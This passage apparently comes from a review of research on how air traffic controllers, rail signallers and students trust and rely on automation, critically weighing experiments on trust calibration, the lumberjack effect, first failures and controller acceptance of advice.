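Griffiths and colleagues used the regular trust ratings to compare each student's average over the last two ratings before a failure with that student's average for the whole session. When trust was one point above the student's own average, the odds of catching the conflict that the automation had missed were 1.36 times as high. A student who would otherwise catch 75 percent of these conflicts would catch about 80 percent. Students who generally trusted the automation more than their peers were no better or worse at catching its misses, and trust did not predict how quickly students responded.

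This looks like the opposite of an earlier result. Griffiths and colleagues (2022), in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, tested 102 students who all used the higher-degree automation. Students with average or high trust took over more slowly after their trust rose. For the high-trust students, each extra point of trust was associated with a 9.79-second delay.

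The two findings contradict each other less than they seem to. The 2022 finding concerned speed, which researchers can measure only for conflicts that students catch, while the 2025 finding concerned whether students caught the conflicts at all. In 2025, the benefit of rising trust appeared in the two groups combined and in the group with the lower degree of automation, but not in the higher-degree group alone, which was the only one that repeated the 2022 conditions. In that group, trust ratings predicted neither speed nor accuracy, so the 2025 experiment failed to replicate the 2022 result but did not reverse it. The experiment also does not show that trust helps only with a lower degree of automation, because letting the effect differ between the groups did not improve the model's fit.

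Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the effect of increased trust on performance depends on calibration. If students trust the automation more because they have become better at predicting its errors, they should catch more of them. If their trust has risen without that understanding, they should do worse, which may be what happened in 2022. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure calibration separately from performance. It therefore fits any result, because calibration can only be inferred from the performance it is meant to explain.

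One version of the idea can be tested with their data. The automation was 80 percent reliable in every scenario, so a rise in trust should help students whose trust was too low for that level, by improving their calibration, and harm students whose trust was already too high, by worsening it. The 2022 results partly fit this pattern, but the researchers looked for it again in both groups in 2025 and did not find it.

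The other version is about resolution, the ability to tell when the automation is likely to be wrong. An experimenter could test this by asking students how likely the software is to have handled particular pairs of aircraft, and checking whether they give lower estimates for the pairs it missed. Students in the lower-degree group had a fair chance of doing this well because the highlighting followed a simple rule. Anyone who had learned the rule could notice when two aircraft at the same height and on converging paths were not highlighted.

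The link between trust and success may also have simpler explanations that don't involve calibration. Trust and skill may both have grown during the session. In another experiment from the laboratory, trust rose with time on the task until the automation failed, and the models Griffiths and colleagues describe had no term for time. Workload could also explain the link. Each one-point rise in a student's workload divided the odds of catching a missed conflict by 1.75, and the researchers analysed workload and trust in separate models. If students trusted the automation more when their workload was low, trust would predict success even if it had no effect on performance.

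Chance may also have contributed to these results. For the combined groups, the researchers tested four ratings against two measures of performance, looking at differences between people, changes within a person and the interaction of the two. If none of the ratings mattered, about one of these 24 tests should still come out significant at the 5 percent level. Four did, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but it could easily explain one. Trust ratings would give a supervisor little basis for deciding when an operator needed help.

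### The lumberjack claim

Researchers have proposed that a higher degree of automation improves performance and lightens workload while the software works, but makes people recover more slowly and perform worse when it fails, because they have lost track of the situation. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues, which covered 18 experiments.

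They ranked the versions of automation in each experiment from least to most, ranked people's performance with each version, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it got worse with every step. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure. The trade-off was sharpest in experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that chooses or carries out an action, where the averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure.

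These figures are less solid than they look. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured recovery from a failure, and in five of those it got worse with more automation. The −0.90 appears to be the average of just two experiments. The method also ignores effect size. An experiment comparing two degrees of automation would score −1 if recovery was significantly slower with the higher one, whether by one second or one minute.

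The 2025 experiment is a reasonable test of the claim because highlighting a pair of aircraft and ordering a climb fall on opposite sides of the line. The results partly support the claim. Recovery was slower with more automation, as predicted, but not significantly less likely, and the drop in workload was not significant either. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure routine conflict detection or how well students followed the traffic, so they could not test the rest of the claim.

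The strongest published criticism, made by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of those four used military personnel, one on tasks outside their expertise and the other on a task from an imagined future. Of the remaining two, one used airline pilots and the other used air traffic controllers. Only the experiment with controllers measured recovery from a failure, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. The meta-analysis therefore had no evidence from professionals for the lumberjack claim that a higher degree of automation worsens recovery from failure, although a single null result is weak evidence against it.

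Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the claim on licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Crews ran test procedures manually and with three degrees of software automation. With more automation, the operators handled faults no worse and scored higher on a measure of situation awareness. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

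In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) argue that the experiment should have tested failures of the software that supported the crews. That software kept working, and the faults were in the plant, such as a valve that did not close. They also object that each condition had only eight crews, that nobody measured routine performance, and that the awareness test had operators identify which readings were important rather than report their values. The operators reported more trouble keeping track of the process as automation increased.

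The first objection matters most for traffic control. The lumberjack claim is about operators whose software has failed, not those dealing with a disruption while the software works. The nuclear experiment suggests that a higher degree of automation need not hurt operators whose software is working, and may help them. It provides little evidence about controllers whose conflict detection has failed. Wickens and colleagues accept that evidence from realistic work has not settled that question.

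### When reliability changes and trust does not

All of these experiments kept reliability constant, so they cannot show whether people adjust when automation gets better or worse. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, varied reliability gradually, though with online workers rather than students and a much simpler task. Participants judged whether blue or orange squares were more common in a grid split 51 to 49. An automated aid then gave its answer, and participants could keep theirs or switch. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other.

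Every ten trials, participants rated how far they could trust the aid. The average rating did not change significantly in either group, but participants' behaviour did change. Holland and colleagues measured how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with their first one. This measure, which they call dependence and which is close to compliance, tended to rise in the group whose aid improved and to fall in the other.

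The change in behaviour was modest, though. The estimated slopes were 0.02 and −0.03 per block, so dependence changed by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points while reliability changed by 50. The difference between the two slopes was significant, but neither slope was significant alone. The researchers had also cut the sample from 139 people to 80 by excluding those whose first answers were barely better than guessing.

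People's dependence on an aid can also change while their beliefs about it stay the same. Suppose a participant is right 70 percent of the time unaided, and the aid's errors are independent of theirs. If the aid is 50 percent reliable, the participant is wrong in only 30 percent of their disagreements. If it is 90 percent reliable, that rises to 79 percent. If people feel even slightly less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, they will switch in a larger share of disagreements with the better aid, simply because they are more often wrong in those disagreements.

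Participants' final accuracy followed the aid's reliability much more closely, but this is even weaker evidence that they adjusted their reliance on it. If a participant always switches to the aid's answer in 40 percent of disagreements, their accuracy will still rise from 62 to 82 percent as the aid's reliability rises from 50 to 100 percent.

Trust continued to fall in an earlier experiment with the same changes in reliability. In Dalhousie University's *most people dont trust automation*, one of the researchers says that it fell through all 300 trials in the group whose aid was improving, even after the aid had become perfect. One proposed explanation is that people who start with a poor aid quickly learn to disregard it and then stop noticing what it does. Holland and colleagues report that trust also fell in the group whose aid got worse, so the decline may have had little to do with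 reliability. They suspect that their own participants lacked the feedback to judge how well they were doing. The students who classified ships for Strickland and colleagues learned the right answer after every decision, and their estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards the true value. When operators seldom find out whether the software was right, their trust may stay stable only because they have learned nothing new about it.

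### The first failure

Once students have seen the automation miss one conflict, they know that it can miss another. The first failure is therefore the closest laboratory equivalent of what most operators face, and an experimenter can observe it only once per person. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) gave participants conflict-resolving automation that failed only once. They told participants to expect either high or low reliability, throughout the experiment or at particular times.

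Participants trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability, and they were better at detecting the failure when they expected low reliability. Since none of them had yet seen the automation fail, the difference must have come from the instructions. This is encouraging for calibration in abnormal situations, where an operator may know that snow or an outage has made the software less dependable before seeing any error. But more detections do not prove better judgement, since Masalonis's controllers, given similar information, also reported more false conflicts.

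Bowden and colleagues also found that the automation reduced participants' workload but did not improve their performance on the tasks left to them, and that participants felt less engaged. This counts against the common argument that automation frees operators to attend to other things.

Misses seem to be harder to notice than false alarms. Foroughi and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors, one miss and one false alarm. The miss was identified by 34 percent of participants and the false alarm by 67 percent. With so few people, the true figure for the miss could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 45 percent, but the gap is large. A false alarm draws attention to the error, but a miss produces no alert, so participants have to be checking already to notice it.

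This may explain a result that does not fit the lumberjack claim. In another experiment at the University of Western Australia, 192 participants each used one of several combinations of automation and experienced a single failure. The failure did far more harm at the lower degree of automation. When the software that only highlighted aircraft failed to highlight a conflict, the share of participants who missed it was 42 percentage points higher than when the software that resolved conflicts failed to resolve one. Participants had apparently come to use the highlights to decide where to look, so they relied on the software's silence, in the sense used earlier, and did not check pairs without a highlight. Students in the 2025 experiment had six failures to learn from, and by the end may have stopped taking a missing highlight to mean that a pair was safe.

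Some participants in that experiment had automation that both highlighted conflicts and resolved them. When only the resolving part failed, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds faster than participants who had the resolving part alone, because the highlighting still showed them the conflict. When both parts failed together, more of them missed the failure than participants who had never had the highlighting.

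Experiencing one automation failure does not necessarily make people careful. A researcher quoted by General Aviation News (2009) expected that it would, and gave her participants another simulated air traffic scenario in which the automation failed again. Those with higher levels of automation still had poorer situation awareness and were slower to detect the second failure. Knowing that the software can fail is evidently not enough if the way the work is arranged still leaves operators poorly aware of the traffic.

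How trust itself recovers after a first failure is less clear. In the 2025 experiment, failures came about 15 minutes apart on average, and students rated their trust around five times between failures. Those ratings could show how far trust fell after the first failure and how long it took to recover, but Griffiths and colleagues used them to predict how students would handle the next failure.

### From one failure in five to one in thousands

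Experiments like these isolate causes well. If students randomly assigned to a different display are 12 seconds slower than the others, something about the display is responsible, and designers of real systems have a reason to look for the same effect. The 12-second figure does not carry over to real operations, because the students had about an hour's training, spoke to no pilots, could resolve any conflict with two clicks, and risked losing part of a bonus of 5 to 20 Australian dollars.

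The failure rate is a bigger obstacle. Six missed conflicts in 90 minutes would amount to 6,000 a year for a controller who worked 1,500 hours. Being asked about trust every three minutes may also have reminded the students that the software could fail, although the timing of the questions did not reveal when it would.

Checking automation is less worthwhile when failures are rare. Suppose it takes five seconds to check whether the automation has dealt with a conflict. If it misses one conflict in five, an operator will find a failure for every 25 seconds of checking, on average. If it misses one in 10,000, finding a failure takes nearly 14 hours. The operator may still have a duty to check, because a missed conflict could kill hundreds of people, but it would be surprising if anyone kept checking as attentively as a student who has just seen the software fail. Professionals could therefore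 do worse than students on a first failure even if their trust were perfectly calibrated. They might also do better, since an experienced controller scans the traffic from habit and may notice a converging pair without setting out to check the software. Student experiments cannot determine which effect is larger.

These experiments are also poorly suited to testing whether reliability or understanding matters more to trust. In the 2025 experiment, the software missed six of 30 conflicts for no reason that students could discover, such as a storm, missing flight plan or failed sensor. Students could learn little more than how often it failed, so reliability was bound to look important.

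## Simulator experiments with working controllers and signallers

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave fully qualified controllers a conflict detection aid. Their results suggest that an expert's habit of scanning the traffic is not enough to make up for conflicts the aid misses. The controllers worked in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots choose their own heading, height and speed and are responsible for keeping their distance from other aircraft. Controllers would manage the overall flow and step in only if separation fell below a set value.

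Metzger and Parasuraman compared controllers' performance with and without an automated aid. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and it improved performance and reduced mental workload. In the second the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. The experiments did not test whether a higher degree of automation is worse than a lower one, but the second shows that an aid can make professionals less likely to detect a conflict. The controllers may have assumed that no alert meant no conflict, or the aid may have drawn their attention to other aircraft. Detection scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

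An aid can make controllers worse at finding the conflicts it misses and still increase the total number found. Suppose a controller working alone finds 90 of every 100 conflicts. With an aid that finds 95, the controller acts on all of those but finds only half of the other five, for a total of 97.5. If a storm reduces the number the aid finds to 70, the controller finds half of the other 30, for a total of 85, which is fewer than the controller would find alone. In this example, the aid helps only if it finds more than 80. A controller could therefore be right to rely on the aid in ordinary traffic but not in a storm.

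### Six signallers and a closed platform

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2014) tested six signallers on automation they already used every day. All were men who had worked for at least five years in a large London signal box. The training simulator worked exactly like a real workstation, and the signallers knew both the area and the timetable.

Each signaller ran the same half hour of traffic three times. In one run, automatic route setting chose and set the routes. In another, the signaller had auto-routes, a simpler function that sends every train arriving at a given point along the same path until the signaller cancels it. In the third, the signaller set every route by hand. After 15 minutes a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to send trains around it and manage the delays.

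The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes. The simulator scored each run against the timetable, and an observer timed what the signallers did. The observer classed watching the screens as active monitoring if the signaller was sitting up and passive monitoring if the signaller was sitting back.

| | Automatic route setting | Auto-routes | Manual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
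| Workload before the closure (1–9) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Workload after the closure (1–9) | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Performance over the whole run (%) | 85 | 82 | 75 |
| Passive monitoring (seconds per 15 minutes) | 365 | 236 | 22 |
| Placing reminders (seconds per 15 minutes) | 14 | 3 | 2 |

Signallers' workload was lowest with automatic route setting both before and after the closure, but the advantage was smaller afterwards. Signallers rated their workload 2.6 points lower with automatic route setting than with manual control before the closure, and 1.8 points lower after it. The advantage over auto-routes fell from 1.5 points to 0.7. Balfe and colleagues suggest that this may be "clumsy automation", a term for systems that help most when people need help least. The term applies only in part, because automatic route setting still reduced workload compared with manual control at the busiest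 time.

The signallers' behaviour changed most sharply in the same condition. With automatic route setting, they spent much of the first 15 minutes sitting back. After the closure they sat up and monitored actively about as much as in the other two conditions. Balfe and colleagues propose that the steep rise in workload reflects the effort of getting back into the details of the traffic. Part of the rise must also come from extra work, because signallers who are already setting routes by hand have fewer new tasks to take on when a platform closes.

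The use of reminders is the most informative evidence about reliance. A reminder is a marker that a signaller places on a signal or piece of track to stop anyone setting a route over it. Its main purpose is safety, and signallers needed some reminders around the closed platform in all three conditions. But they spent several times as long placing them when automatic route setting was on, because a reminder also stops the software from sending a train where the signaller does not want it. They left the software to set routes in the rest of the area. A disruption requires this kind of selective reliance, and the signallers who showed it had years of experience of where the software goes wrong.

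The experiment does not show that the signallers' trust was well calibrated, because Balfe and colleagues did not ask them how far they trusted the software or measure how often its decisions were right after the closure. They cite a common estimate that automation less than 70 percent reliable is worse than none, but they had no figure to compare with it. The disruption was also easy to adjust to. A researcher announced it, it affected a known place, and the experimenters kept telephone calls to a minimum and chose an event that did not require the railway's special rules for failures. Real disruptions often involve many telephone calls and heavy use of those rules, and they last longer than 15 minutes.

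A more serious gap is that the simulator gave only one performance score for each half hour, so the scores do not show how well signallers coped with the closure. If automatic route setting had scored 95 percent before the closure and 75 percent after it, and manual control had scored 75 percent throughout, the averages would be close to the real ones. All of the software's benefit would then have come in the quiet half before the closure. The averages would fit equally well if all of it had come after the closure.

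Auto-routes did nearly as well as automatic route setting. The three-point difference in performance was not significant, and two of the six signallers scored higher with auto-routes. Signallers can predict an auto-route's actions exactly, unlike those of software that weighs the delays of competing trains. This may have made up for auto-routes being less sophisticated, although the experiment did not test how well signallers understood either system.

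### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

A controller who rejects a machine's advice may distrust the machine or may just think that piece of advice is poor. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) recorded how each of 16 professional controllers solved a conflict, then later showed them their own solutions as a machine's recommendations. This held the quality of the advice constant, at least in the controller's own eyes.

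*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a procedure in which each controller first worked through simulated traffic by hand, meeting the same conflict four times without knowing it. The researchers scripted a recommendation from the four solutions. When the controller met the conflict again in a later session, a supposed decision aid recommended either the controller's own solution or a colleague's different but safe one. No algorithm worked out the solutions. Westin uses "strategic conformance" to mean the match between how the machine and the operator solve a problem.

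Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more and responded to them faster than they did with their colleagues' solutions. They still rejected their own solutions 25 percent of the time.

A controller with no prejudice against machines could also reject their own recorded solutions 25 percent of the time. Suppose a controller solves a certain conflict in the recorded way three times out of four, and always rejects a recommendation that differs from what they would do that day. They will reject the recorded solution 25 percent of the time, whether they believe it came from a person or a machine. The 25 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often distrust of the machine led controllers to reject a solution they would otherwise have accepted.

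The same team looked for the cause in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015). Fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, each solved one conflict four times. Eleven were consistent about whether the aircraft they turned first should pass in front of the other or behind it, and the other three chose each option twice. The controllers were much less consistent about the details, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A controller shown a replay of one particular turn could easily have preferred a different one that day, so inconsistency might account for much of the 25 percent.

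To test for prejudice directly, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some recommendations came from a human controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20. With only one rejection, the experiment could not show whether the supposed source affected acceptance. In questionnaires, the controllers slightly preferred the human source and rated its solutions as a little safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. These ratings came from very few people.

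The 95 percent acceptance rate is better evidence about compliance than about prejudice. Some controllers said that they had accepted recommendations they disagreed with, and one explained that they "had no reason to distrust them". That was reasonable, because the researchers had told all the controllers that the recommendations would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, so accepting them would do little harm. On duty, a controller who accepted every recommendation would be relying on a guarantee that no supplier can give, and an observer who saw only the acceptances could not tell whether the controller had assessed the recommendations first.

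The nine trainees were choosier, accepting 78 percent of recommendations based on their own solutions and 67 percent of those based on a colleague's. Westin and colleagues count this as a replication of the original finding, but it is a weak one. Each percentage is based on 18 recommendations, and the difference of 14 acceptances against 12 was not statistically significant.

The trainees also used two versions of the display. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's present speed, and the other showed safe headings at every speed the aircraft could fly. Trainees said the fuller display made it much easier to understand the aid's recommendations, but they accepted the same number with each version. Better understanding should change which recommendations people accept, not necessarily how many, but all of the advice in this experiment was sound, so the trainees had no bad advice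 to detect.

Based on this work, Westin warns that an aid which solves problems as its user does can win acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs. Matching the controller's style might help a good tool gain acceptance in its first weeks, but it would help a bad tool just as much. A matched tool would also repeat the controller's mistakes, and its agreement would look like a second opinion supporting them.

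### MAHALO and machine-learned advice

The European project MAHALO used machine learning instead of replays. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) drew on the project's two years of work to write guidelines for future AI systems. Westin, Borst and colleagues report its main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The experiment involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, a large sample for this field, and the analysis covers 32 of them.

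Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine tasks and recommended a heading change whenever it detected a conflict. Some recommendations were based on the controller's own habits, some on the group's habits, and some came from a model that used neither and optimized for fixed criteria, such as a short detour. The researchers had planned to train a separate model on each controller's solutions but had too little data, so they worked out the personal recommendations themselves from patterns in how each person had worked.

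The kind of advice controllers preferred varied by country and by conflict. For one conflict in Italy, controllers agreed most with the optimised recommendations and rated them as more like their own solutions than the personal ones. For the same conflict in Sweden, they preferred both personal and optimised recommendations to the group ones. For the other conflict in Sweden, they preferred personal and group recommendations to the optimised ones. The Italian ratings raise the question of whether the personal recommendations reflected each controller's own way of solving conflicts. Westin and colleagues accept that these recommendations were the least stable, since each was based on just six solutions and most controllers had varied theirs.

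They offer a better explanation, the distance the advice would leave between the two aircraft. The optimised model aimed for about seven nautical miles in Italy, where it gave its advice early, and more than ten in Sweden, where it gave it late. When the researchers split the controllers by how close their own usual distance was to the model's, the closer group generally responded better. This analysis involved 84 comparisons (seven measures, three displays and two conflicts in each country), so about four should have been significant by chance. Eleven were, ten of them in the expected direction. The general pattern is probably real, although any one of the 11 results might not be.

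The experiment also varied how much the display explained. The simplest version showed only the recommended heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the fullest also added text stating the intended distance. More explanation had no significant overall effect on acceptance. The trend was towards lower acceptance, although the researchers had expected an increase. One likely reason is that controllers who could see the intended distance could tell it was not the one they would choose.

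Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should be judged by whether it supports an informed decision, and that it ought to reduce acceptance of poor advice. This matters to anyone who measures trust by acceptance. An explanation that led controllers to reject half of an aid's bad recommendations and none of its good ones would improve their calibration but lower their acceptance rate.

MAHALO did not test for that improvement. Seven miles and ten miles both exceed the usual five-mile minimum, so a controller who changed one to the other was mostly expressing a preference. The experiment measured agreement, understanding, workload and response time, among other things, but controllers were not asked directly about trust. It provides good evidence about what makes controllers accept safe advice, but little about whether they would notice unsafe advice.

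### Predictions that are wrong by degrees

A recommendation to reroute or slow an aircraft depends on a prediction of its future position, which is rarely exactly right. For example, an aircraft expected to cover 100 nautical miles at a ground speed of 450 knots will arrive 37 seconds late if it meets 20 knots of headwind that the forecast left out. The operator has to judge how far to trust a number that is somewhat wrong, because the software has neither missed an event nor raised a false alert.

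*The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013) reports a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center in which retired controllers had to bring Atlanta arrivals to a fixed point within about 20 seconds of a scheduled time. The software displayed how early or late each aircraft would be and, on request, recommended a speed. Over twelve 55-minute runs the researchers introduced six combinations of error in the wind forecast and in the software's assumptions about how aircraft descend.

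Although twelve retired controllers took part, only four worked the sectors under test. One of the four stopped using the speed recommendations after the second run, leaving three in the analysis. That controller complained that the tool was "jumping all over the place", even in the runs with no added error. Hunt treats this as a case of disuse. It is also an example of the feedback loop described earlier, in which an operator who abandons a tool stops collecting evidence about it. Because the analysis excludes the least trusting controller, the results describe only people who trusted the tool enough to keep using it.

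Hunt measured reliance as the difference between the speed the software recommended and the speed the controller gave the pilot. This difference was related to the delay shown on the display in only two of the six conditions, both with moderate or large wind errors. Hunt concludes that controllers changed their strategy as the software's accuracy changed, and then changed it back.

The evidence for this is weak. A relationship that is significant in one condition and not in another may be about equally strong in both. If controllers were responding to inaccuracy, the condition with large errors of both kinds should have shown the effect most clearly, but it did not show it. Hunt also removed as aberrations three cases in which the controller's speed differed from the recommendation by more than 15 percent, though these may have been the clearest examples of a controller overruling the software.

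The controllers rated their trust on eight statements after each run. Trust stayed high throughout, dipping only in the condition that combined a large wind error with a realistic error in aircraft performance. Reliance also shifted in that condition, but when it shifted a second time, trust did not dip. Hunt takes this as a sign that trust and reliance are related but separate, and suggests that the controllers had adjusted to the first disturbance and were not troubled by the second.

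The distinction between trust and reliance has plenty of other support, but this analysis adds little to it. The analysis treated every answer as if it came from a different person, so three controllers answering five positive statements counted as 15 observations. One person's answers to similar statements are bound to resemble each other, so the dip in trust looked more certain than it was. Trust also did not follow accuracy. It was higher in the condition with the same wind error and a larger performance error than in the condition where it dipped, although it should have been lower.

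### What a few professionals can and cannot show

Professionals are expensive and hard to recruit. Balfe and colleagues had to stop at six signallers because the signal box was short of staff. Six people can be enough to reveal a large effect if researchers can measure it repeatedly. Each signaller worked in all three conditions and rated their workload every two minutes, so the researchers could compare many ratings from the same person across conditions.

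Each controller can experience a first failure only once, so the measurement cannot be repeated on the same person. If six controllers each face one silent failure and three of them miss it, the true miss rate among all controllers could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points would take about a hundred controllers, three times as many as MAHALO recruited. Small studies of professionals are therefore weakest at measuring how often operators miss a first failure, which matters most for safety.

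Participants may also be more alert than usual, because a controller who volunteers for a simulation can guess that something will go wrong. Bowden and colleagues found that people who expected low reliability were better at detecting an automation failure, so professionals are probably better at catching failures in a simulator than on an ordinary shift. This makes Metzger and Parasuraman's result more worrying, because controllers with an aid did worse on the critical conflict than controllers without one, even though suspicion of the aid should have helped them.

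The participants were experienced in the job but often new to the tool. Westin's controllers used an experimental display, and in the 2015 simulations all the traffic flew at a single height and at twice real speed. Hunt's controllers had two days of training on prototype tools, so any trust they reported was a few days old at most. Only Balfe's signallers had formed their trust over years of real work, and they also relied on the automation most selectively. This comparison mixes different jobs, tools and measures, but it fits the idea that people learn a system's weaknesses by working with it through many disruptions.

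None of these experiments staged a silent failure during a disruption. Balfe's simulation could be extended to do so. A few minutes after the platform closed, the software would stop setting routes in a distant part of the area without any message, and the researchers would time how long a signaller busy around the platform took to notice.

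## Observation and questionnaires in working control rooms

Researchers cannot stage a silent failure in a working control room, but they can watch people use automation they have known for years and ask what they think of it. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, did both with 21 British signallers who worked with automatic route setting. The observations date from 2010 or earlier, since Balfe's doctoral thesis, *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (2010), had already described them. The thesis also contains interviews in which signallers explain what they do when traffic is disrupted.

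### How signallers spent 90 minutes

The study covered two workstations in each of four signalling centres. A researcher observed three sessions at each workstation, always from 4:30 to 6:00 in the afternoon, so that the timetabled traffic was nearly the same each time. All the signallers were men with at least five years' experience of the software, and three of them were on duty for two sessions. Every five seconds the researcher recorded the signaller's activity as monitoring the screens, planning, communicating, intervention, quiet time or, at one centre, operating level crossings by camera. Intervention meant using the controls to set a route or otherwise direct the system. Quiet time meant anything unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper, chatting or making tea.

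| Share of the session (%) | Average | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | 48 | 16 | 73 |
| Intervention | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Quiet time | 22 | 4 | 66 |

Quiet time, when the signaller was doing something other than signalling, ranged from under four minutes to 59 minutes per 90-minute session. Differences between workstations explain some of this variation, but signallers handling the same trains at the same workstation also varied widely. Balfe and colleagues conclude that how much a signaller monitors and intervenes depends more on the individual than on the workstation.

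The repeated sessions support this only in part. One signaller divided his time in almost the same way at two different workstations. Another intervened much more on one day than on another at the same workstation, although both days ran smoothly and the researchers could find no reason for the difference. Most signallers had only one session, so we cannot tell from the study whether those who intervened often always do so or did so only in that session.

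### Understanding, intervention and monitoring

After the session, each signaller rated 19 statements about the software on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The topics included its reliability, competence and predictability, how well the signaller understood it, and overall trust. Balfe and colleagues expected signallers with less trust to monitor more, intervene more and take less quiet time. To test this, they grouped the signallers at each workstation as low, medium or high for each activity, then compared the ratings of the low and high groups.

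Signallers who intervened little agreed more strongly than those who intervened a lot that they understood how the software worked and why it made its decisions. They also agreed more strongly that they trusted it, that they could rely on it to work properly, and that it gave explicit information about its next actions. Those who intervened a lot were more likely to call it unpredictable. Signallers with a lot of quiet time found the software easier to understand and had more confidence in decisions they were unsure about. No rating differed significantly between those who monitored a lot and those who monitored little.

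Poor understanding can lead to intervention because the software does not show in advance which route it will set. Suppose a late express and a freight train are approaching the same junction, and the signaller wants the express to go first. A signaller who does not know how the software prioritises the two trains must set the express's route manually, or block the freight train, before the software acts, even when it would have sent the express first anyway. Balfe found examples in video interviews that other researchers had recorded with signallers in 1999. One signaller blocked a signal in case the software sent a train out in front of another, and explained, "You don't know what it's going to do to be honest."

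The influence could also run the other way, because signallers who leave the software alone see more of its unaided decisions and have more chance to learn how it makes them. The ratings also measure how well signallers think they understand the software, and they may overestimate this. On average, they agreed that they understood how it works. The software follows fixed rules, so it always makes the same decision in the same circumstances, but six of the 21 signallers disagreed that it would.

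Monitoring may have shown no link with trust because signallers have other reasons to watch the screens. Whether or not they trust the software, they need to know where the trains are in case a driver telephones or a signal fails. Monitoring also seems to fill spare time, since signallers who found someone to talk to monitored less. In addition, the total time spent monitoring doesn't show what they were watching. A signaller who distrusts the software at one junction and stares at that junction may monitor for no longer than a colleague who glances around the whole area.

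The comparison was also small, with eight signallers in the low-monitoring group and six in the high-monitoring group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of more than about one and a half standard deviations. In the pasteurisation experiments, people watched automation less the more they trusted it, and the same could still be true of signallers.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

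Balfe and colleagues excluded the three repeat sessions and two others with significant disruption, leaving 19 signallers, of whom eight were low interveners and five were high. They compared 19 ratings for each of three activities, making 57 tests, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If trust were unrelated to behaviour, about three tests would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, seven of them for intervention and all in the expected direction.

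Those seven results are not independent, because the same 13 people gave all the ratings, and someone who likes the software will tend to agree with every favourable statement about it. None of the results is significant after a standard correction for 57 tests, which would require a p-value below 0.001. The lowest is about 0.016.

Signallers who trust the software more probably do intervene less. The evidence that understanding the software matters more than being able to rely on it is weaker. Low and high interveners differed by about 1.6 standard deviations on whether they understood how the software works, and by about 1.4 on whether they could rely on it to function as it should, but thirteen people are far too few to show that the first difference is really larger.

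The design also made any effect of reliability hard to detect. The researchers compared signallers at the same workstation, who were using the same software with the same faults. All 21 agreed that it performs well in normal running, so their answers to that statement could not distinguish the two groups. Student experiments whose failures follow no discoverable pattern are biased towards finding an effect of reliability, so the signallers' results need not contradict them.

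The analysis also included the one signaller who had chosen not to use route setting at all. He was probably one of only five high interveners. Other interventions had little to do with trust. For example, signallers often stepped in to bring a second train into an occupied platform because the software cannot do this.

The study's main limitation for calibration is that it covers almost entirely normal running. Of the 24 sessions, 13 had no problems and eight had minor ones. The other three had larger infrastructure problems and are not in the trust analysis. The study therefore relates trust to intervention when the software was mostly working well. It cannot show whether the signallers who trusted the software would have intervened soon enough when it was working badly.

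### What signallers do when traffic is disrupted

The questionnaires do suggest that signallers trust the software selectively. These are some of the average ratings in Balfe's thesis, on a scale where 5 is strong agreement:

| Statement about the software | Average |
| --- | --- |
| It performs well in normal running | 4.57 |
| I understand how it works | 4.10 |
| I understand why it makes its decisions | 3.10 |
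| I trust it | 2.90 |
| It signals trains as competently as a signaller | 2.29 |
| It performs well in disrupted conditions | 1.67 |

The overall trust rating of 2.90 is close to 3.12, the midpoint between the ratings for normal and disrupted conditions, so it may reflect a combination of the two rather than mild distrust in general. A signaller who trusts the software in normal conditions but not in disrupted ones would give the same overall rating as one who is unsure of it in both, although the first signaller's trust may be much better calibrated. The separate ratings are more informative, but they do not prove good calibration, because nobody measured how often the software's decisions were right in either condition. One former signaller estimated that it does what it should 85 to 95 percent of the time.

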